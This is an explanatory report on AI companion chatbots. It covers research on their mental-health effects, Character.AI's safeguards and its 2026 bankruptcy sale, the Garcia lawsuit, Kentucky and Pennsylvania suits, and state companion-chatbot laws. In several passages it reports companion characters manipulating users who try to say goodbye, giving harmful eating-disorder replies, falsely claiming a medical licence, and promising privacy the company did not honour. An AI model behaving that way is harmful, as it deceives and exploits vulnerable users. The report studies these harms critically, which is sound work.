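Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared Reddit users' posts from the year before they first posted in a Replika forum with those from the year after. They identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". The comparison groups were people who posted about general assistants such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and Reddit users who posted about neither. The researchers matched users on their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of mental distress,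 then calculated:

Effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

The subtraction removes changes that affected everyone, such as a general rise in gloomy posts. After joining, Replika users used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more grief and focused more on other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as possible benefits.

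This is better evidence than a single survey, but it can't rule out that the distress came from an event the earlier posts did not reveal. Someone whose partner has just died may both join a Replika forum and write about loneliness because of the death. The starting point was also a person's first forum post, which could come months after they started using the app. The researchers identified users from posts written since January 2023, shortly before Luka restricted erotic role-play, so some of the distress may have been about losing that feature.

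Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying a change that users did not choose. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares forum posts from before and after an update that removed a feature, and adds controlled experiments. A user's state of mind can't explain the timing of the update. However, this design tests whether changing a companion hurts users, and changing a loving companion could cause more grief than changing an abusive one.

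### Why a test result is not a rate

Researchers control what the user says in a simulation, so simulations are good evidence of what makes a chatbot respond harmfully. They can't show that a reply injured anyone, because no real user takes part. They also can't show how often ordinary users receive such replies.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* describes why its team scripted risky scenarios: sensitive topics might not come up in an open-ended chat. When simulated users with eating disorders talked about compensating for what they had eaten, 62.5% of Replika's replies were harmful. To turn this into a rate for ordinary use, one would need to know how often real users bring up the subject:

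Harmful replies on a topic as a share of all replies = share of replies on that topic × harmful share within it

As a hypothetical example, if one in 1,000 of Replika's replies were about eating disorders, the harmful ones would make up about 0.06% of all replies. Someone with an eating disorder might still raise the topic every evening and get a harmful answer most of the time. The average for all users would be a poor measure of that person's risk.

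Neither ParentsTogether Action's count of 669 harmful replies nor the unsafe response rates on 16 character platforms measure how often characters give harmful replies in ordinary use. Only the companies have the complete chat records needed to calculate that rate.

### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials assign companion chatbots by chance, so lonely people can't choose which group they join. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average.

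The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire on belonging and satisfaction with social life) or the effects they saw on their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

People who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships. The correlation with positive effects was 0.71 on the last day of the study. But their scores on the social health questionnaire were not linked to how humanlike they thought Replika was. Users' own accounts of how a companion has affected them, good or bad, may therefore be unreliable.

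The trial makes a large average effect from three weeks of light Replika use unlikely. With groups of 78 and 77 people, it was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a companion designed to be kind, for as little as ten minutes a day. The results may not apply to someone who spends every evening with Ryan for a year.

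Guingrich and Graziano also cite two 2025 studies, by Fang and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues, among earlier studies in which people chatted for three to five weeks. Fang's study tested ChatGPT, a general assistant, and had no comparison group without a chatbot. Chandra's compared its participants with people who used AI and the internet as usual. Research on general assistants can help show whether chatbots make people dependent or lonely, but it is weak evidence of how a character written to humiliate or control the user affects people.

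### Two thousand people whom a survey would miss

Lawsuits and screenshots give some idea of how many people a character may have harmed. Calculating the rate of harm also requires knowing how many people used such characters, and those numbers are rarely public.

A survey or trial can easily miss a serious harm if it is rare. In a hypothetical example, if a platform had 20 million monthly users and its characters seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of them, 2,000 people would be harmed, enough to produce many lawsuits and news reports. But a random survey of 1,131 users would have about an 11% chance of including at least one of them, and the survey would need around 30,000 people for a 95% chance. Among the 78 people who completed the Replika trial's chatbot task, the chance would be less than 1%.

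A crisis in one user would not prove that a character was responsible, because some users would have had a crisis anyway. If 10 in 10,000 people had a crisis in a given year without using these characters, and 11 in 10,000 had one when using them, a study would need about 1.6 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A severe but rare harm is therefore compatible with every average result so far, and with benefits for other users. Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the chatbot with relieving suicidal thoughts. Like the reports of harm, the survey doesn't show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

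### Comparing Ryan with a gentler boyfriend

None of these studies compares people who use abusive characters with people who use gentle ones. The goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues come closest. They randomly assigned which users of the same companion got a manipulative line, but tracked people for only minutes afterwards.

A longer study would need to define what it is comparing the character with. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the actual outcome with two alternatives, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. Compared with the second alternative, a jealous companion harms its user if the user becomes isolated but would not have with the better design.

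A trial could test both comparisons with adults who already enjoy possessive characters. One group would talk to Ryan as written. A second would talk to a version of Ryan with the same face, backstory and affection, but without the jealousy and control. A third would use no companion characters during the study. The first two groups would use the same model and platform, so any average difference between them would come from the abusive writing.

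The trial should last several months and measure loneliness, time with friends, spending, and how acceptable people find controlling behaviour in a real partner. It would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers would also have to check the chats, because people given the gentle Ryan might ask him to be jealous or find another character who is.

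No ethics committee should let researchers assign abusive characters to children or to people in crisis, who are the users in the most serious reports. To study these groups, researchers could instead compare users who had a documented crisis with similar users who did not, and look at which characters each group had talked to beforehand. Dated chat logs would show whether the distress began before or after the conversations with the abusive character. The study would need health records, chat logs from the companies, and a very large number of users.

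## What limits have companies set, and do they hold?

Companies check the characters people write, the models' replies and users' ages. These limits stop some harmful conversations, but most have obvious gaps, and few would catch a character like Ryan, who can control the user without breaking any written rule. Character.AI adopted the strictest limit in late 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. A year later the company was bankrupt, and the leading bidder had signed a contract that did not require it to keep any of Character.AI's safety measures.

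### Checks on the character

A platform can remove a character after a complaint or after its own staff find it, but staff can't read everything. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million characters from Character.AI, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 46 years of full-time work. Platforms therefore depend heavily on users' reports and automatic checks.

Character.AI's keyword filter and its reporting system both failed in a case that should have been easy. The filter let through a character described as a "pedophile", which was still online months after Kieserman and colleagues reported it. This one case can't show how many reports the company ignores.

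Even if a site removes a character quickly, its creator can publish the same text again under another name. A character card already downloaded from Chub AI will also keep working in SillyTavern after the site deletes the original.

A longer list of forbidden words would have caught the "pedophile" character but not Ryan, whose definition could contain only ordinary words. It could also block the wrong characters, such as those meant to support suicidal people. A classifier that uses a character's personality and occupation, like the one Wei and colleagues built, avoids some of these errors but makes others.

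### Checks on the conversation

Reply filters catch explicit text more easily than cruelty. The protections for minors missed a lot in ParentsTogether Action's 2025 test, which used accounts registered to children. CompanionGuard, a filter that reads each reply in the context of the earlier conversation, is better at recognising controlling behaviour, but it would also interrupt adults who had asked for a controlling character.

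Since October 2024, every Character.AI chat has included a disclaimer that the character is not a real person. The character can still contradict it, as "Emilie" did by giving a Pennsylvania investigator a medical licence number.

Characters have also made promises about the company. One told users who asked about privacy, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, quoted this reply in a court filing (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company's privacy policy, however, allowed it to transfer personal information if it sold the business. A disclaimer is also of little use to most people who talk to Ryan, because they already know he is fictional.

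Crisis messages appear only when the user types certain phrases, so a direct statement can trigger them, but Sewell Setzer's last exchange with Dany probably would not have. Warnings can also come too late, as they did in Futurism's test of a "pro-anorexia" character.

In 2026 the company announced better access to mental health support and closer monitoring of conversations, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Oberoi could not reproduce the self-harm replies in Kentucky's complaint, which is slight evidence that the product has improved.

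Character.AI also notifies users after an hour-long session. The notice does not end the chat, and according to the US Trustee's filing, typical use is two hours a day. That average doesn't show whether the notice works, since people might stay even longer without it. But if the notice prompts a user to say goodbye, the character may try to keep them in the chat. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, 26.5% of Character.AI's replies to a goodbye were manipulative.

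### Checks on the user

In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing parents how long their teenager spends on the site and with which characters. Parents receive it only if the teenager adds their address, and it leaves out the conversations. This protects teenagers' privacy, but it also means parents can't see a suicidal message or a sexual scene. Such an email could have alerted Garcia to Dany while her son was alive, though chatting with a *Game of Thrones* character might have looked like a harmless hobby.

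Parental tools and other safeguards for minors don't protect a child who registers as an adult. For years, the main age check was the date of birth that users typed in. When Character.AI announced its under-18 restriction in October 2025, it said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside age-checking services. Some American states now require age checks.

Any such method will misjudge some people. Suppose a platform has 10 million adults and 1 million teenagers who claim to be adults, and its age check is right 95% of the time for both groups. It would miss 50,000 teenagers and wrongly flag 500,000 adults, who might then have to submit a selfie or an identity document to keep talking to Ryan. A less sensitive check would wrongly flag fewer adults but miss more teenagers.

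The under-18 restriction began with a limit of two hours of chat a day, which the company planned to reduce until a full ban on open-ended chat took effect by 25 November 2025. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The ban protects teenagers better than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising a harmful reply. A 14-year-old whose age the platform identifies correctly can't have open-ended chats there, but can still go to another platform. The restriction doesn't change the characters for adults.

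### What the bankruptcy did to voluntary limits

A company can usually drop a limit it adopted voluntarily, and so can its next owner. Character.AI's sale raises that possibility. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International.

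According to the Illinois Attorney General, 40 attorneys general warned the court two days after the filing that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them. They also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's template contract for bidders, filed on 5 November, contained none of the nine.

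Press reports give different prices and numbers of states, mostly because they describe different stages of the case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price or number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | States file a notice of their concerns | 39 states and the District of Columbia |
| 14 November | Company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as opening bidder for the app | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities |
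| 20 November | States object to the proposed sale | 41 states and the District of Columbia |
| 2 December | Company announces that Smirks and Pangs has won the auction | More than $32 million in cash and other consideration |
| 2 December | Company announces that Disney has won a separate licence to some of its technology | $20 million |

The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International. At least 42 states and the District of Columbia joined an earlier objection to the Disney licence, according to the Oregon Department of Justice (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

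In the original contract, which Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expire when the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale. The contract also requires a court order that would let users' chats move without fresh consent, protect the buyer from claims over past conversations and add no duties the buyer hasn't accepted. The judge does not have to grant the order.

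The buyer was hard to assess at first. Smirks and Pangs was formed one day before Character.AI chose it, and the company asked the court to keep its financial backer secret, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The judge approved it as the opening bidder only on condition that the company name the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

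The states also persuaded the court to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November. She advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy, but the judge makes the decision. Her task concerns the chat records much more directly than the characters' behaviour.

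In their November objection, the states said the sale of those records would cover more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The data include chats about self-harm and eating disorders, IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The states want the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

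The company has since moved towards the states' position on one point. It says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, will go to Smirks and Pangs. This is a real concession if the final order contains it, but it may leave gaps. The sale could still include the account of a child who registered as an adult. It could also include chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 15, and the states specifically object to selling chats that users created as minors.

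Excluding old accounts also does not by itself keep new teenagers out of open-ended chat. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but a statement in an announcement is much weaker than a duty in a court order. The buyer's cash payment equals only about three months of Character.AI's recent losses, so the buyer will need to cut costs or earn more. Looser limits might attract users, but they could also bring more of the lawsuits that hurt the previous owner.

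The states argue that the platform can't legally be sold without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. If the court agrees, the buyer would have to keep at least some of the limits. The sale hearing is on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December if the judge approves it.

### Should the models go too?

Leaving children's accounts out of the sale would not remove what the models may have learned from them. Character.AI discloses that it trains on users' interactions, and Kentucky alleges that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them.

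When a company trains a model on a chat, the numbers inside the model change, and those changes remain after the company deletes the chat. People can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. Even if they can't, the company keeps the commercial benefit of data that it may have had no right to use.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has required companies to delete models before. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy specified children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information Kurbo collected from children under 13. Everalbum, a photo app company, had to destroy models and algorithms built with users' biometric information. The states cite such cases in their objection and ask the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. The European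 Data Protection Board, made up of the European Union's privacy regulators, also lists deletion as a possible remedy when a company uses personal data unlawfully.

These precedents support the remedy but don't establish that it applies to Character.AI. WW and Everalbum settled with the FTC, while Character.AI has not agreed to delete its models, and no court has found that it trained them unlawfully. The federal rule on parental consent also protects only children under 13. Many of the minors who used Character.AI were presumably older, so the states would need other legal grounds for excluding models trained on those older minors' chats.

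The court may be able to find out which models are affected. The states say Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants the court to review these records before any sale. But at the company's recent rate of losses, a two-month delay would use up about half the value of the winning bid. Deletion could also leave the buyer without a working product until it trained or licensed a replacement, and the company's creditors would probably receive less.

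Deleting the models could protect children's privacy and stop a company from profiting from their data, but it would do little about abusive characters. A new model trained without children's messages could still follow Ryan's definition and play him as jealous.

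## Can companies be held liable under existing American law?

Companies can probably be held liable in some cases. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google to proceed, and in 2026 Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under state law. But Garcia's case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the companies were at fault. The claims most likely to succeed concern how a company built and described its product, while a claim based only on a character's cruelty would probably fail.

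### What a user of Ryan would have to prove

Suppose an adult has talked to Ryan every evening for a year, has lost touch with friends and now has severe depression. This user could sue the platform on several legal grounds.

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts commonly ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a safer design was practical. Ryan's jealousy is a weak basis for a claim, because anyone who picks a possessive boyfriend expects it. The user would have a better case if Ryan kept pleading after the user stepped out of the story and asked for help, because the platform could have trained the model to break character then. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists other features that could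 support a claim, including excessive agreement with the user and inadequate ways to end a conversation.

Some lawyers oppose strict liability for AI altogether. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor who argues that courts see the injury but not the wider benefits, and could discourage products that do more good than harm.

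A company can also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger that it should have known about and that they could not easily see. A label such as JanitorAI's "Dead Dove" tag warns users that Ryan is abusive, but not that talking to him for a year might isolate them. A user would still have to show that a better warning would have changed what they did, which is difficult for someone who chose Ryan because he was abusive.

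To win a negligence claim, a user must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and injured them as a result. They need not show that a chatbot is a product. Many states limit compensation for purely emotional injuries, so a user whose only injury is emotional would face an obstacle that the parents of a child who died would not.

The company may also invoke an arbitration clause, a term of use that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This defence is weaker against children. In one of the Texas cases, an arbitrator found that a child's claims fell outside the clause, and a federal magistrate judge let those claims proceed in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

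### The Garcia ruling on speech

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case at the start. At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. The company relied mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-awarded damages in private lawsuits.

Character.AI's lawyers cited failed lawsuits that had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, Courthouse News reported. They argued that characters' words deserve the same protection as songs and games unless they fall into a narrow exception such as incitement or obscenity. They also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech, according to an analysis from AEI, an American think tank.

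Garcia replied that speech requires a speaker who intends to express something, and that a language model has no intentions. According to the National Constitution Center, she cited *Texas v. Johnson*, the Supreme Court's 1989 decision on flag burning. Character.AI answered that the test for intent applies to conduct such as burning a flag, while its characters produce "pure speech". In a brief supporting Garcia, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose.

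The argument about intent applies less well to Ryan than to a general assistant, because a person wrote Ryan's character definition to portray a possessive man, as a novelist would. However, that person did not choose the words of any particular reply.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output of Character.AI's model was speech "at this stage". This left the company free to raise the question again with more evidence, so the ruling was narrower than Courthouse News suggested when it reported that she had said language models are not speech. She also accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive the characters' words, according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center.

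Law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech. His *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that the harder question is who the speaker is. The company avoided that question by focusing on listeners, which kept other defences open but gave up some of its strongest free-speech arguments. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

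Even if characters' words are speech, a company could still be liable for things like false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. But a claim over Ryan's insults would then be very difficult, since American law protects much cruel speech.

### The Garcia ruling on products and other claims

Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims Garcia based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on "ideas or expressions within the app". She pointed to the lack of age checks and reporting tools. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

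Under this approach, Ryan's jealousy is an idea or expression, while the lack of an age check is a possible defect. Training a model to keep people talking is less clear, because it is a design choice that affects the user only through Ryan's words. Goldman argues that the distinction therefore fails, since nobody can describe the defect without describing the app's output. He also thinks product liability should apply only to physical goods.

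He also argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring them online. That objection became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. The decision concerned sexual material, so it helps claims about sexual role-play more than claims about a controlling boyfriend character.

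The judge's decisions on the other claims were mostly favourable to Garcia:

| Claim | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Could proceed | By releasing the app, the companies created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sex with minors | Could proceed | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sex |
| Failure to warn | Could proceed | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
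| Deceptive practices | Could proceed | Some characters insisted that they were real people or had labels such as "Therapist" |
| Unjust enrichment | Could proceed | The companies received subscription fees and her son's personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The companies' conduct was not outrageous enough, and any such conduct was not directed at Garcia |

The dismissed claim, which covers outrageous conduct that causes severe distress, most resembles a complaint about abuse. That description fits some of Ryan's behaviour quite well. But the law applies the standard to the company's conduct, and publishing a fictional bully for people who want one is much less outrageous than bullying those people directly.

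Google remained in the case too. Garcia alleged that the model originated at Google and that Google helped integrate it into the app and supplied cloud computing. Conway accepted that these facts could make Google the manufacturer of a defective component. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, citing concerns that Google employees had raised about such models in 2021. Goldman worries that any company that supplies a model for someone else's chatbot could become liable in the same way, and that model makers might respond by refusing to let others adapt their models. This could affect companies that license models to character platforms as well as those whose models people use through SillyTavern.

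Conway's order does not bind other judges. Goldman cites a federal ruling in Illinois, *Angelilli v. Activision*, that rejected claims about the addictive design of the game platform Roblox, partly because the First Amendment protects features that make expression engaging.

### When did the case end?

Press accounts differ on when Garcia's case ended. JURIST and Legal Newsline report that the judge dismissed it on 7 January 2026, when the parties told her they had agreed to settle. Jones, writing in November, says it was "settled and dismissed last month", which would be October 2026, and cites entry 278 on the court's docket.

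The dates probably refer to different steps, with the agreement and first dismissal in January and the final dismissal in October. The January order gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had agreed only "in principle" at that point. In February the settlement was still pending and a law firm was still arguing over its share of the fees, according to the case history in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

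The agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The terms were not public at the time.

A settlement is not an admission or a finding of fault. Companies settle weak claims to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, and strong ones to avoid losing at trial. Because this case settled, no appeals court reviewed the May 2025 ruling. The settlement also ended a dispute over whether a founder could be personally liable. One founder had argued that he could not be sued in Florida because he had never done business there, while Garcia argued that he had essentially controlled the company.

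### Who wrote Ryan's reply?

When Ryan tells the user, "Your sister doesn't love you like I do", the creator has made Ryan jealous, the user has mentioned the sister, and the model has generated the words. The company has trained or selected the model, assembled the prompt and sent the reply. Who counts as the author matters under Section 230, a 1996 federal law.

Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. But a company loses this protection for content it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

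A federal appeals court applied that rule to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, in 2008. The site lost its immunity for questions it required people to answer about matters such as sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for what people wrote in an open comment box. A character definition resembles the comment box, so a platform probably has strong protection for merely publishing Ryan's description.

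Ryan's reply is different because the company's own system, not the creator, produced it. The company could argue that its model is a neutral tool that follows the creator's instructions. This argument is stronger when the definition calls for the exact behaviour at issue than when the model adds something new, such as the false licence number that "Emilie" gave. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text that AI generates. His remark was not a ruling, however, and the Garcia order did not settle the question.

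The defence is weakest when the company also writes the character, as xAI did with its companions, because nobody outside the company has defined the character. The user has still contributed to the conversation, however.

Section 230 is also in tension with the First Amendment defence, which works best when a company says the words are its own protected expression, because Section 230 requires it to say they came from somebody else. Companies can often argue both in the alternative, but a judge may find the combination unconvincing. Neither defence determines who should pay when several people contributed. A user could in theory sue Ryan's creator, but creators are often anonymous and may have little money.

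### Proving that the character caused the injury

Even with a valid claim, a plaintiff has to show that the company's conduct probably caused the injury. Courts in injury cases often ask separately whether this kind of product can cause this kind of injury and whether it caused this plaintiff's injury.

Companies can use the weak research on the first question in their defense. JCOTS found little evidence that particular chatbot designs cause emotional harm across the population, although it supported new laws because of the severe individual cases. The three-week Replika trial found no significant effect on loneliness, which would help the company that hosts Ryan, despite the trial's limits.

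Chat logs can be strong evidence for either side on causation. A jury in the Garcia case would have had to weigh Dany's last message to Sewell Setzer against earlier messages discouraging him from hurting himself, along with the other circumstances of his life. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide, with exceptions when the suicide was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Garcia did not have to prove causation to defeat the motion to dismiss, so the ruling is weak evidence that she would have won at trial.

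### Kentucky and Pennsylvania avoid some of these problems

State officials can sue under laws that focus on a company's conduct, which often spares them from proving how a chat affected one person. The Kentucky Attorney General calls Character.AI "defective and unreasonably dangerous" but brings no product liability claim. The lawsuit against the company and its founders has five counts:

| Count | Legal basis | Allegation |
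|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consumer Protection Act | The company misled people about the product's safety and hid known risks |
| 2 | Consumer Protection Act | It unfairly collected children's disclosures and used them to train its model and earn subscriptions |
| 3 | Consumer Data Protection Act | Continuing to process data from children under 13 without parental consent would break the law |
| 4 | Other state privacy laws and the state constitution | It collected children's chats and health details without consent or adequate security |
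| 5 | Unjust enrichment | It should give up money gained through unlawful practices |

The first count could apply indirectly to a character like Ryan. If a platform tells parents that it is safe for teenagers while its characters threaten and isolate them, the offence is the misleading promise, which the chats help to prove. The state would have a much weaker case on this count against a platform that openly advertises abusive characters to adults. Kentucky also alleges unfair practices, which normally means practices that cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Manipulating users who try to say goodbye fits this definition better than scripted insults do, because a user can avoid Ryan by choosing another character but doesn't expect an ordinary companion to try to keep them from leaving.

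Kentucky is seeking an injunction, the company's gains and up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of the Consumer Protection Act. The total penalties would depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation. For example, if it found 10,000 wilful violations, the maximum would be $20 million.

The privacy counts concern data, so they apply regardless of how a character behaves. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act already requires parental consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at such children or knows the user is one. Kentucky's new data law has a similar protection, and this was the attorney general's first lawsuit under it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

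Pennsylvania's Department of State brought a narrower case, with a single count under the Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine or claiming authority to practise it, including by using a title such as "physician". The state does not have to show that anyone was injured, so the defendant cannot defeat the claim by disputing that it caused harm. According to the Shapiro Administration, the state asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues.

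It is hard to decide who claimed to be a doctor. The law firm Dechert points out that the company did not describe itself as one and that a user created Emilie. Pennsylvania argues that Character.AI practised medicine unlawfully by allowing its system to make the claim. The company's standing disclaimer that characters aren't real would support treating Emilie as fiction, but she gave a false licence number in answer to a direct question, which makes her look much more like a real service. This law would not cover Ryan unless he claimed to be a doctor, even if he told the user to stop seeing one.

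Texas has also investigated characters that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Character.AI's bankruptcy pauses most private claims against it. States can usually continue cases that protect the public, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process.

### The federal inquiry into companion chatbots

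The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Replika's maker and JanitorAI were not on the list, although both offer more role-play than some of the seven.

The FTC ordered the companies to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm to children, and enforce age limits. It issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law, so they are not evidence of wrongdoing. The agency can publish what it learns or use it in later enforcement. The answers could also help distinguish scripted abuse from commercial manipulation.

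## What do the American companion-chatbot laws require?

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond when someone mentions suicide or self-harm. Most also restrict sexual or manipulative conversations with minors. Adults get much less protection, and a platform can still offer Ryan to them. New York added a second, stricter law in October. Starting 1 January 2027, it bars companies from offering almost any role-play character unless they have checked that the user is an adult.

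### Which products count as companions

A platform has duties under these laws only if its characters fit the legal definition of a companion. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243 (2025), also requires that the system be capable of meeting a user's social needs. Ryan easily meets both definitions. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that general assistants may meet them too, because the definitions depend on what a system can do, even if people mainly use it for something else.

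Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition. It covers a system only if the company designed it to simulate a lasting relationship and it remembers earlier conversations or preferences, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Ryan does all of this if his platform saves the chat. A detective character who discusses only an invented murder may fall outside the law.

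The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). That wording would include the detective.

California, Oregon, Washington and Connecticut exempt a chatbot inside a video game if it talks only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A *Call of Duty* soldier could therefore threaten to torture the player and still be exempt. The same soldier on Character.AI would not be exempt, because it isn't part of a game and can talk about other subjects, such as the user's divorce. Game studios may struggle to keep the exemption, because they would have to ensure that no player can steer the model onto a forbidden topic.

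The same four states exempt customer service bots, internal business tools and most voice-controlled speakers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) also exempts narrow, task-specific tools, unless their main function is discussing mental health. A character platform would struggle to qualify for this exemption, since a character like Ryan will talk about anything.

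Connecticut also exempts a company that supplies a model to someone else and doesn't solely decide how users encounter it. This probably exempts OpenAI and Anthropic when someone uses their models through SillyTavern. If the user runs a downloaded model at home, it is hard to identify any company providing a companion.

### Duties that the twelve states share

Tobey and colleagues compared twelve companion-chatbot laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force at the time, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

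Every law requires a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. In California and Oregon, the general duty applies only if a reasonable person might otherwise believe that the character was human. Washington requires the notice in every case, at the start of a conversation and then every three hours, or every hour for minors. People typically spent two hours a day on Character.AI, so many would never see a three-hourly reminder, but they would see an hourly one.

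Washington and Connecticut also require reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, even to an adult. If the user sincerely asks Ryan whether he is a real person, he should not say yes. The laws are less clear about what he may say if another character in the story accuses him of being a robot, because neither makes an exception for fiction.

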